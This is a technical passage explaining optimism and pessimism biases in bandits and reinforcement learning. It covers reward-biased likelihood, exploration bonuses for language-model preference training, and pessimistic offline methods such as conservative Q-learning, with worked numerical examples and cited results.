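log-likelihood of the data under θ + a(t) × J(θ),

where t is the number of rounds so far. They called this reward-biased maximum likelihood. The weight a(t) must grow without bound, but more slowly than t, as √t and ln t both do.

In the lever example, J is 0.5 under the 0.4 model and 0.8 under the 0.8 model, so the 0.8 model gets an advantage of 0.3 × a(t). A blank on the first pull lowers its log-likelihood relative to the 0.4 model by ln 3, or about 1.10. With a(t) = √t, the advantage exceeds 1.10 in round 14, and the agent tries B again.

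If a(t) stopped growing at 3, the head start would never exceed 0.9, and that one blank would rule out B for good. A higher limit would make the mistake rarer, but a long enough run of bad luck could still cause it. Without a limit, the head start eventually makes up for any deficit, and the true model's deficit is unlikely to be large. The chance that a given false model ever fits 1,000 times better than the true one is at most 1 in 1,000. So in the long run, J(fitted) ≥ J(true).

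The weight must also grow more slowly than t, or the data could never outweigh it. Suppose B really pays 0.4. Each pull of B then moves the log-likelihood towards the true model by about 0.38 on average. With a(t) = t, the head start grows by 0.3 per round, so the agent would pull the worse lever in about 79% of rounds forever. With a(t) = √t, it needs only about 79 such pulls in the first 10,000 rounds, at a cost of 0.1 coins each. Because the data eventually outweigh a slowly growing weight, the fitted model is still right about the policy in use, and J(fitted) ≤ J(true) still holds.

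*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) explains that the two inequalities together imply that J(fitted) equals J(true), so the agent's policy is optimal. The agent may still be wrong about actions it has given up, but those errors no longer reduce its reward.

The stored estimate is itself biased here. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (Liu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) works out the case of a bandit with normally distributed rewards. The agent's fitted model estimates the mean reward of the arm it is about to pull as the sample mean plus a(t)/n, where n is the number of pulls of that arm, as if the arm had paid out a(t) extra coins. With a(t) = 2, an arm that has paid 5 coins in 10 pulls is estimated at 0.7. Anyone who reads that figure as a forecast will be misled. In this simple case, the agent could make the same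 choices by keeping ordinary sample means and adding a(t)/(2n) to them, much as UCB1 adds its bonus.

A complicated model may not allow such a shortcut, but the method still needs only a value for J and a likelihood. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Hung and Hsieh, 2022) uses it with neural networks because it puts the bias in the network's parameters and requires no confidence intervals.

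The original proof covers only the long-run average, so it allows regret to grow at almost any rate slower than t. Liu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for bandits with a(t) = C ln t, but for normally distributed rewards their proof requires C to be at least 256 times the variance divided by the gap between the two best arms. An agent does not normally know that gap, so they also give a version that estimates it as the agent learns. Mete and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for Markov decision processes, again with a constant that depends on an unknown gap. In their simulations, the method had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that uses confidence bounds.

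### Averages that come out too low

The same one-sided error appears in plain averages, even when the agent never gets stuck. Suppose two machines each pay 1 coin half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent pulls each once, then gives its third pull to the one that did better, or to the first machine if they tie. After three pulls, the first machine's expected average is 0.4375 coins, below its true mean of 0.5.

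- If it paid at first (probability 1/2), it gets the third pull, and its average is 0.75 in expectation.
- If both machines drew blanks (probability 1/4), it also gets the third pull, and its average is 0.25 in expectation.
- If it drew a blank and the other machine paid (probability 1/4), its average stays at 0.

The expected sample average for an arm is 0.4375, although its true mean reward is 0.5. The agent pulls an arm more often after good early results, and the extra pulls bring the average back towards the true mean. After bad early results it pulls the arm less, so an average that is too low tends to go uncorrected.

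Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this bias is general. At any time fixed in advance, the expected sample mean of each arm is at most its true mean if the agent's rule for choosing arms meets two conditions. First, a better record for an arm must never make the agent less likely to pull it. Second, when the agent passes over an arm, that arm's record must not affect which other arm it pulls. Greedy rules, ε-greedy rules and a leading upper-confidence-bound rule all meet both conditions. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March had already described the same mechanism in people and firms. They called it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too.

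*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives an exact formula for the bias in an arm's average. The bias is the negative of the covariance between that average and the arm's number of pulls, divided by the expected number of pulls. If a thousand gamblers play the three-round game, their total winnings from the first machine divided by their total pulls of it come to about 0.5. The average of their individual averages is about 0.44, because it weights every gambler equally and those with the worst records have the fewest pulls.

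This is bias only in the statistical sense, because a posterior average with the right prior stays calibrated no matter how the agent chose its pulls. But an agent that relies on sample means tends to underrate the arms it has neglected, and raising those estimates moves them in the right direction.

In the three-round game, though, the average is too low by only about 0.06, whereas UCB1 adds more than 1 to an arm with so few pulls. Optimism improves accuracy mostly by making the agent collect more data. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with three arms, each lasting 500 rounds. Under the optimistic rule, the bias in the best arm's average soon shrank to almost zero. Under the greedy rule, it levelled off below zero because in some runs the agent had abandoned that arm for good.

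Averages from self-chosen data can also be too high. Shin and colleagues show that the direction of the bias depends on when the agent stops and which arm it reports. If a gambler plays a machine that pays out half the time and stops at the first payout, the expected value of the observed payout rate is 0.69. Choosing the arm with the best record also raises the expected average. An agent may therefore need to lower its estimate for its favourite arm and raise its estimates for neglected arms.

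### The same trap in training language models

Developers train language models partly on preferences. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry, assigns each answer a reward and bases the chance that an answer is picked on the difference between the two rewards. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is picked about 73% of the time. Developers then train the policy, here the language model itself, to maximize its average reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference.

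The popular method direct preference optimization (DPO) does both steps at once. For the best policy under any reward, the reward of an answer equals β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability), plus a constant for each prompt. Fitting the policy's probabilities to the comparisons therefore also fits a reward.

In online training, the comparisons involve answers from the current model, so an answer it almost never writes gets almost no feedback, like lever B. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can delay learning for a long time, even with only two possible answers. For any small enough β, some reference model is so unlikely to give the better answer that online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable score for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for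 β = 0.01.

An upper confidence bound would help, but nobody has a good way to compute one for a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, turn instead to reward-biased likelihood and credit Kumar and Becker. Their method, VPO, picks the reward function r that minimises

negative log-likelihood of the comparisons − sign × α × J(r),

where J(r) is the highest score, after the penalty, that any policy could get if r were the true reward. The constant α sets the strength of the bias. For online training the sign is +1, which favours reward functions under which a high score is possible. For a fixed dataset it is −1, which makes the same formula pessimistic.

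Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, a difficulty that Kumar and Becker did not have. Adding 1,000 to every answer's reward leaves the fit to the data unchanged but raises J(r) by 1,000, so the agent could satisfy the bias toward high J(r) without exploring. Cen and colleagues therefore require the reward to average zero over a fixed distribution of baseline answers.

For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives a familiar answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. Rewards are set to average zero over the reference model's answers. If the few comparisons so far are evenly split, a reward lead of 2 for either answer fits them equally well. If the unusual answer leads, the rewards are −0.2 for the familiar answer and 1.8 for the unusual one, and J is 0.29. If the familiar answer leads, the rewards are 0.2 and −1.8, and J is only 0.11. The bias therefore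 favours the unusual answer, and the best policy for the first pair of rewards gives that answer 45% of the time.

The zero-average rule also makes J(r) easy to compute. It equals −β times the average, over the baseline answers, of ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability). So in practice, the optimistic version of VPO is DPO with an extra term that lowers the probability of the baseline answers, leaving more probability for other answers. For rewards that are linear in known features, Cen and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds. In a test on a ten-armed bandit, a suitable α gave slightly higher regret than plain model-fitting in the first 100 iterations but lower regret in the long run, as one would expect if the agent gave up some early reward to explore.

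Xie and colleagues independently developed a very similar method, XPO, which adds a single term to the DPO loss to lower the probability of answers sampled from the reference model. They prove that the number of rounds it needs no longer grows exponentially as β shrinks. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations with and without the term. With it, the model scored higher on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (29.4 versus 27.3) and Arena-Hard (27.2 versus 24.9). But they warn that changing the random seed can shift these scores by 3 or 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

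The bounds in both guarantees still grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to comparisons against weak answers. An answer whose reward is 5 higher than its opponent's wins 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is 6 higher wins 99.8%, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. The paper's algorithm bases the bonus on the chance of winning instead of the reward, and periodically replaces the source of the opposing answers with a better one. The number of comparisons it needs then grows only polynomially with the range.

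### Are these bonuses really optimistic?

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) argues that the theory behind the earlier bonuses fails. If J(r) is the bonus and the reward is replaced with DPO's formula for it, the bonus becomes β times the logarithm of the sum of the policy's probabilities over all answers. That sum is always 1, so the bonus is always 0, and adding it doesn't change the policies that training produces. If the penalty uses certain other measures of distance from the reference model, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference, so it pulls the model back towards familiar answers.

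The proof leaves out Cen and colleagues' zero-average rule, which keeps the bonus from vanishing. In the example above, J was 0.29 for one reward function and 0.11 for the other. Li and colleagues also object that VPO's implementation uses rejected answers as the baseline, and these need not have an average reward of zero. But they accept that the losses used in training, including those of VPO and XPO, do encourage less common answers under the usual penalty. So the proof counts against the bare formula, and against extending it to other penalties, more than against the methods used in practice.

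Their replacement, the general exploratory bonus, is a family of terms that push harder towards an answer the rarer it is under the reference model. Rarity is a rough substitute for uncertainty, because gibberish is also rare, and because after several rounds of training the learner may have plenty of data on answers that the reference model seldom gives.

Li and colleagues trained two small models for three iterations each and used another model as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the base model under the usual penalty.

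| Bonus | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| J(r) without adjustments | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| General exploratory bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

The first two rows match because the unadjusted bonus is zero there. The proof predicts that this bonus does harm when the penalty is based on the Hellinger distance, and in that case it lowered the win rate from 72.7% to 71.5% on Mistral and from 71.1% to 68.2% on Llama. The new bonus beat plain DPO by one to three points, a small margin given how much Xie and colleagues' scores varied between runs. It also barely changed the variety of the answers, as the share of distinct two-word sequences went from 0.270 to at most 0.274.

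A harder test gives better evidence that the bonus helps exploration. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed about 5,000 that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained the model on the rest, which it seldom solved. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, the share solved rose from 23.2% with plain DPO to between 28.2% and 29.5% with the bonus, and on OlympiadBench it rose from 57.8% to between 64.6% and 65.8%. On the easier MATH500, where DPO already solved 89.8%, the gain was about 3 points. They did not run VPO or XPO on this test, so the results support adding an optimistic bonus but do not show that their bonus is the best one.

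## Why does underrating the unknown help an agent that has only old data?

UCB1 can tolerate overrating a machine because the next pull of that machine helps correct the mistake. An agent that has only a fixed dataset, such as ten years of hospital records, can't try an option to check its estimate, so its errors remain. When it picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose error happens to be large and positive.

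### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose an agent has seen one pull of each of two machines, and each machine pays one coin half the time. Each sample mean is unbiased, because it is 1 or 0 with equal probability. But the higher of the two is 1 unless neither machine paid, so it averages 0.75. With ten machines, the highest averages 0.999. An agent that picks the machine with the highest sample mean then expects almost one coin per pull but gets half a coin on average.

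The same thing happens with any set of unbiased estimates. In every dataset, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The estimate for the best option averages to its true value, so the highest estimate averages at least that much, and more if a different option sometimes gets a higher estimate.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) describe the cause as a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. The error in any one machine's mean averages zero, and so would the error of a machine chosen at random. But the agent chooses using the same data that contain the errors, so the error of the machine it chooses is positive on average.

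*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified "systematic overestimation of utility values" as a main reason reinforcement learning often failed when combined with neural networks. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) uses it to explain why ordinary algorithms do badly on fixed datasets.

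### A hundred machines

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pulls of one slot machine, 700 of them wins, and one pull of each of 99 other machines. Each win pays one coin. The well-tested machine's true win rate is 70%, and the others' is 50%. About half of the 99 single pulls were wins, so about fifty machines have a perfect record. A greedy agent picks one of these over the well-tested machine and earns an average of 0.2 coins less per pull for as long as it plays.

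The greedy agent needs more data on the bad machines. Bringing the chance of a wrong choice down to about one in ten takes about 60 pulls of each, or nearly 6,000 in all. A million more pulls of the well-tested machine would not help, because the agent's estimate for that machine was already right.

The greedy agent can choose wrongly even when the other machines are much worse than this. Buckman and colleagues describe a case with 1,000 machines, where the first pays 99% of the time and appears in the dataset 10,000 times. The other 999 pay 1% of the time and appear once each. At least one of them has almost certainly paid on its only pull, so the greedy agent almost always picks a bad machine and gives up an average of 0.98 coins per pull. Chen and colleagues describe a similar error with only two arms, whose rewards average 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation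 of 1. If the dataset has a single pull of the bad arm, the greedy agent's expected loss is at least 0.075, however many pulls of the good arm the dataset contains.

Buckman and colleagues argue that these datasets, though they look contrived, resemble ordinary problems with many states, where choosing a policy is like choosing a machine. A grid of 64 squares with four possible moves on each has about 3 × 10³⁸ policies, most of which are bad and nearly all poorly tested.

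A pessimistic agent subtracts a confidence radius from each mean before it compares them. Chen and colleagues use a radius of √(2 ln(4A/δ) / n), where A is the number of arms, n is the number of times the arm was pulled and δ is the chance of failure the user accepts. With 100 arms and δ = 0.2, this is 3.9/√n. The well-tested machine then scores 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, while a machine pulled once scores 1 − 3.9 = −2.9 if it won and −3.9 if it drew a blank. The agent therefore chooses the well-tested machine. Chen and colleagues chose their formula for noisier rewards than these, so the radius is wider than necessary, but any multiplier above 0.31 in place of 3.9 would lead to the same choice here.

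No machine can pay −2.9 coins, so these scores are as useless for forecasting as UCB1's were. A calibrated agent with a uniform prior would get this example right without pessimism, since it would rate a machine with one win in one play at 2/3 and also keep the well-tested one. But subtracting the radius needs no prior and comes with a guarantee.

### Which arm's uncertainty matters

Suppose that each arm's true average lies within one radius of its sample mean. Let the agent choose the arm with the highest score, where

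score = sample mean − α × radius.

An α of 1 makes the agent pessimistic, 0 makes it greedy and −1 makes it optimistic. Three facts limit its loss:

- the best arm's true average is at most its sample mean plus its radius, which equals its score plus (1 + α) times its radius;
- the best arm's score is at most the chosen arm's score;
- the chosen arm's score is at most its true average plus (1 − α) times its radius.

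Putting these together, the loss is at most

(1 + α) × best arm's radius + (1 − α) × chosen arm's radius.

In the hundred-machine dataset, the best arm's radius is 0.12 and that of every other arm is 3.9. All three agents can use the same data, but they get very different guarantees:

| Agent | Limit on the loss | Its value here | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2 × chosen arm's radius | 7.8 | 0.2 |
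| Greedy | best arm's radius + chosen arm's radius | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | 2 × best arm's radius | 0.25 | 0 |

A loss can't exceed 1 coin per pull, so only the pessimist's guarantee is useful. It limits the loss to the width of the best arm's interval, however little the agent knows about the other arms. Buckman and colleagues prove a similar formula for whole policies, with α between 0 and 1, that uses the most uncertain policy in place of the chosen one.

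The formula also explains why optimism is useful in online learning and pessimism in offline learning. An online agent benefits when its loss depends on the chosen arm's radius, because each pull shrinks that radius. The best arm's radius may never shrink, because a pessimistic agent can permanently neglect that arm.

An offline agent gathers no new data, so its choices can't shrink any radius. The chosen arm's radius can be very large, because a greedy or optimistic agent is drawn to lucky results from few samples. The best arm's radius depends on whoever collected the data, and doctors and engineers usually try good options more often than bad ones. A limit that depends on the best arm's radius is therefore more useful than one that depends on the chosen arm's.

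If the data contain few trials of the best arm, a weaker guarantee still holds. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that the same proof works with any other arm in place of the best. A pessimistic agent therefore does nearly as well as any well-tested arm, although it may miss a better one that the data hardly cover.

Chen and colleagues measure how well the data cover the best arm with a coefficient C*, which in a bandit is 1 divided by that arm's share of the pulls. The number of pulls needed to come within ε of the best arm grows as C*/ε², and only logarithmically with the number of arms. In the hundred-machine dataset, C* is about 1.1. If the best machine had received only 1% of the pulls, C* would be 100, and the agent would need about ninety times as much data for the same guarantee.

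### How overestimates spread

An agent in a bandit takes the highest estimate once, but in a Markov decision process the Bellman equation takes the highest estimate in every state and passes it back to the previous step, so the errors build up.

Suppose every state offers four equally good actions, and each value estimate has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The highest of the four estimates is 0.6 too high on average. With γ = 0.9, the update passes 0.54 of this back to the actions that lead to the state. Those actions' estimates have their own errors, so taking the maximum adds another 0.6, and the update passes 1.03 back to the step before. After ten steps the excess is 3.5, and with more steps it approaches 5.4.

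Neural networks make the problem worse because they produce an estimate for every action, even those not in the data. If doctors prescribed doses from 1 to 5 mg and patients did better on the higher ones, a fitted line would rate 50 mg above any of them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the updates use the values of actions the new policy would take, while the data show only the results of actions the old policy took. Training the new policy to pick actions with high estimated values steers it towards those whose values are most overestimated.

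### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues fix this by subtracting a penalty at every step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, is essentially UCB-VI with the sign of the bonus reversed. The penalty must be large enough to cover the likely error in the action's estimate, and the algorithm sets any negative result to 0.

Suppose patients need two visits, and a cure at the second is worth 1. In hospital records, doctors gave drug A to 1,000 patients at the first visit and drug B to another 1,000. Everyone who took A came back in condition X, and the standard treatment then cured 700 of them. Everyone who took B came back in condition Y. The standard treatment cured 396 of the 990 who got it, and the other ten each got a different experimental treatment, each with a true cure rate of 50%.

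At least one experimental treatment has almost certainly worked, so a greedy learner values condition Y at 1.0. It then also values drug B at 1.0 and prefers it to drug A, which it values at 0.7. The hospital has plenty of data on drug B, and the data correctly show that it leads to condition Y. The learner's mistake is to overvalue condition Y because of a single lucky patient.

With a penalty of 3.9/√n, the estimated value of each experimental treatment drops to 0, so condition Y is worth 0.28, the value of the standard treatment. Condition X is worth 0.58. Subtracting the penalty for the first visit leaves 0.45 for drug A and 0.15 for drug B, so the pessimist chooses A.

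Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors everywhere, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. In the example this is 2 × (0.12 + 0.12), or about 0.49, and more uncertainty about the experimental treatments would not raise this bound. They also prove that when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case loss by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

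A greedy learner's usual guarantees require good data on every policy it might choose, which is often impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With four actions and 20 steps there are about a trillion paths, so any dataset has little or no data on some of them. A pessimistic learner's guarantees require good data on only one good path.

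The proof assumes that the data come from the same decision process that the agent will face. Hospital records can violate this assumption. Suppose doctors gave drug A mainly to patients who looked healthier in some way that the records leave out. A thousand records would then narrow the interval around the wrong number, and the penalty would give no protection because it shrinks as the number of records grows. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that such hidden links between choices and outcomes are common in observational data.

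### Conservative Q-learning

With large neural networks, pessimistic value iteration meets the same obstacle as upper confidence bounds, because it needs a measure of uncertainty for every action. Kumar and colleagues avoid the need for one with conservative Q-learning, or CQL. Ordinary Q-learning trains a network to predict the value of each action in each state by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. CQL adds a term to what the training minimises:

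α × (average value of the actions the learner now favours − average value of the actions in the data).

The first part of the penalty lowers the values of actions the learner rates highly, and the second part raises the values of actions in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the ordinary training term keeps the values of familiar actions stable, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of unfamiliar ones.

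If there is only one state, the result has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the learner's policy takes an action and q that action's share of the data. Then

CQL's estimate = ordinary estimate − α × (p/q − 1).

Suppose one action makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, the learner takes each half the time, and α = 0.1. CQL lowers the rare action's estimate by 0.4 and raises the common action's by 0.04. The common action may therefore be overrated, but the estimate of the policy's value falls by 0.18. Kumar and colleagues designed the penalty this way because a learner that compares policies needs a lower bound only on the value of each policy, not of each action. Lowering every estimate would make the learner more pessimistic than necessary.

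With α = 0.01 in the hundred-machine dataset, always playing one of the lucky machines gets a value of about −10, because that machine makes up only 1/1,099 of the data. Always playing the well-tested machine gets 0.699.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps a policy's estimated value at or below its true value in every state in the data, assuming the data include every action in each of those states. They also bound how much worse the new policy can be than the one that produced the data. This is a weaker guarantee than one of doing nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover.

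The practical version adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm. Kumar and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets that includes simulated robots learning to run, walk or hop. The table compares it with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no adjustment for old data, and with copying the actions in the dataset. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

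| Robot and source of the data | Soft actor-critic | Copying | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 11.3 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

Soft actor-critic learned almost nothing from the expert hopper data, although simply copying the actions in the data was enough to match the expert. Copying failed on the mixed data because it reproduced the random actions too. CQL did well on both datasets. None of the three methods learned much from purely random hopper data.

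CQL's advantage depended on the amount of data. Given 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012, while the better of two ordinary learners scored 384. Given 10%, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624. On the game Asterix, one of the ordinary learners beat CQL with 10% of the data, 189 to 156.

The CQL penalty is only a rough substitute for uncertainty because it depends on an action's share of the data, not on the number of examples. In the one-state formula, the penalty for a policy that always takes the expert's action is α if that action makes up half the data and 9α if it makes up a tenth, even with a million examples of it in both cases. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a matching pattern for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where CQL's scores fell as the proportion of random data in the mix rose.

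### Early comparisons and newer results

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues tested this difference between penalties on a grid of 64 squares. They compared four learners: one that copied the data, a greedy one, one that subtracted an uncertainty penalty, and one that subtracted a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the data. They classed CQL with the last type. Each learner got 2,000 recorded moves. The researchers varied the policy that produced those moves from random to optimal and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

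The greedy learner did well when the moves were random, because random moves cover everything, and poorly when they came from a nearly optimal policy. Copying the moves produced the opposite pattern. The learner with the uncertainty penalty did best overall. In a second experiment, researchers increased the dataset to 200,000 moves, and the greedy and uncertainty-penalty learners approached the best possible result. The learner that had to stay close to the old policy did not, because its penalty doesn't shrink as data is added.

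They then trained neural networks on four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves per dataset. They had no usable uncertainty estimate for the networks, so they tested only the pessimistic learner that stayed close to the data. It generally matched copying on expert data and beat it on more varied data. The exception was Freeway, where it barely beat copying even though the greedy learner was nearly optimal on moderately random data. These results are weaker evidence than those from the grid because each setting had only three trials.

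Later work established much more exactly how much data a pessimistic agent needs. With many states, C* becomes the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. Chen and colleagues' 2026 monograph gives a proof that a refined version of pessimistic value iteration comes within ε of the best policy with about S × C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²) recorded transitions, where S is the number of states. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Unlike the guarantee for UCB-VI, this guarantee is optimal without a huge initial amount of data.

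For 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and C* = 2, the learner needs about 2 million transitions to come within 1 coin of the best total, ignoring constants and logarithms. The environment has 10 million transition probabilities, so the learner can find a good policy with too little data to estimate them all. A learner that could use a simulator to sample any action in any state would need about 10 million transitions by the corresponding formula, because it has no old policy to guide which actions it samples.

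Jiang and Xie describe a method for problems with too many states to count visits. The learner keeps every candidate value function that fits the data about as well as the best one, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. How much data the learner needs depends on how well the dataset covers the policy it has to match, and on the number of candidate functions and policies. Finding the lowest value can take a lot of computation, but it is manageable when the candidate functions are linear in known features.

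When the goal is the long-run average reward, a dataset may need to cover states that the best policy visits only briefly. Suppose a delivery robot starts in a garage and never returns to it. In the long run, it spends none of its time there, so a dataset could match its long-run behaviour perfectly without showing how to get out of the garage. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, prove that no amount of such data is enough in general, but that the learner needs only a limited amount of data on the states the robot passes through. Apart from logarithmic factors, about T² records of the right action in each such state are enough, where T is the average number of steps that the best policy takes to reach a suitably central state from the worst starting point. If T is 20, roughly 400 records per state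 are enough.

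## Is pessimism always the better bias for a fixed dataset?

The usual advice is that optimism has no place in offline learning. Chen and colleagues call optimistic approaches "inherently inapplicable" there, and Steier calls optimism "counterproductive". Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined this advice for bandits and found less support for it than one might expect. They give each arm the score

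sample mean + a / √n,

where n is the number of pulls of that arm in the dataset and a is a number fixed in advance. This is the family of rules from the last section with the sign reversed, so a negative a makes the agent pessimistic and a positive one makes it optimistic.

### The same worst case for every sign

Xiao and colleagues let a take any value from −β to β, where β = √(2 ln(k/δ)), k is the number of arms and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true average lies within a radius of β/√n of its sample mean, where n is the number of times that arm was pulled. When this holds, the earlier limit on the loss, a weighted sum of the best arm's radius and the chosen arm's, is at most 2β/√n_min, where n_min is the number of pulls of the least-tested arm.

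This limit does not depend on the sign of a. With 100 machines, at least 10,000 pulls of each and δ = 0.2, β is about 3.5, and the agent loses at most 0.07 coins per pull whether it is pessimistic, greedy or optimistic.

No other rule can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the least-tested arm is either slightly better or slightly worse than a thoroughly tested one, by about 1/√n. The arm's n pulls are too few to reliably distinguish these two cases, so any rule will often choose wrongly in at least one of them. Every value of a in the range therefore comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case regret.

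Pessimists and optimists fail on different problems. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) construct a bad case for each. The pessimist does badly when the least-tested arm is the best one, and the optimist does badly when that arm is slightly worse than all the others. The two losses are about equally large, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer either bias.

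### No rule is best on every problem

A stricter standard compares a rule on each problem with the best any sensible rule could do on that problem. In online learning, Lai and Robbins's optimistic rule meets a standard of this kind in the long run. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet it offline, even with only two arms.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pulls of one arm and 10 of another. The rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the arms' true average rewards differ by 0.5. The table gives the chance of choosing the worse arm.

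| Rule | Well-tested arm is better | Well-tested arm is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (a = −2) | 0.2% | 42% |
| Greedy (a = 0) | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Optimistic (a = 2) | 42% | 0.2% |

With two arms, the adjustment raises one arm's estimate relative to the other's, by 0.43 in this example. The pessimist raises the well-tested arm and the optimist raises the other. Xiao and colleagues show that the greedy rule is the best compromise for a pair of mirror-image problems like this one, so no rule can get both error rates below 6.6%. But when the well-tested arm is better, the greedy agent errs about 27 times as often as the pessimist. With ten times as much data, it errs about 1,500 times as often, and the ratio grows without limit as data increases.

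The theorem concerns ratios between losses that shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so even a large ratio can mean a small difference in loss. With ten times as much data, for example, the greedy agent chooses the worse arm only about once in a million datasets.

### When each sign wins

Xiao and colleagues also derive conditions under which each rule is sure to do well:

- A pessimist needs one good arm with many pulls, however few pulls the other arms have.
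- An optimist needs many pulls of every arm that is worse than some good arm, however few pulls the good arm has.
- A greedy agent needs many pulls of both the good arm and all the worse ones, and in that case the pessimist and the optimist do well too.

Suppose the well-tested machine among the hundred had won only 300 of its 1,000 pulls and really pays 30% of the time. The other 99 still pay half the time and have one pull each. With the earlier penalty of 3.9/√n, the well-tested machine scores 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, while a machine that won its only pull scores −2.9. The pessimist therefore chooses the well-tested machine and gives up 0.2 coins per pull, as much as the greedy agent gave up in the original example. It would make the same choice even if that machine had lost all 1,000 pulls.

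The greedy agent and the optimist both pick a machine that won its only pull, and they lose nothing by doing so. A calibrated gambler with a uniform prior would also leave the well-tested machine, because they would rate even a machine that paid nothing on its only pull at 1/3, which is higher than their estimate for the well-tested one.

The optimist's success here doesn't depend on luck. If the confidence intervals hold, it can lose at most twice the radius of the machine it chooses. The only machine worth less than the best has a radius of 0.12, so the optimist can lose at most 0.25, while the pessimist's limit is 7.8.

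A much smaller penalty would have worked in both versions. With any multiplier between 0.31 and 0.72 instead of 3.9, the agent chooses the well-tested machine if that machine won 700 times and rejects it if it won 300 times.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that pessimism relies heavily on whoever collected the data. If the best arm has more than half the pulls, an agent can ignore the rewards and pick the arm with the most pulls. When the best arm's share is two-thirds, this rule loses at most 0.003 coins on average with 100 pulls in the dataset, and that limit falls exponentially as the dataset grows. The guaranteed limit on a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of pulls.

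A pessimist with a large enough penalty also picks the most-pulled arm. If the best arm has less than half the pulls, that choice can fail completely, while a moderate penalty is close to optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty is optimal both in this case and when the best arm has more than half the pulls.

Rashidinejad and colleagues find that pessimism is close to optimal, which seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the sign of the bias doesn't matter. Sentenac and colleagues point out that the two analyses allow different worst cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm has at least a given share of the pulls. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of pulls of each arm and let any arm be the best, including the one with the fewest pulls.

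### Does pessimism win more often?

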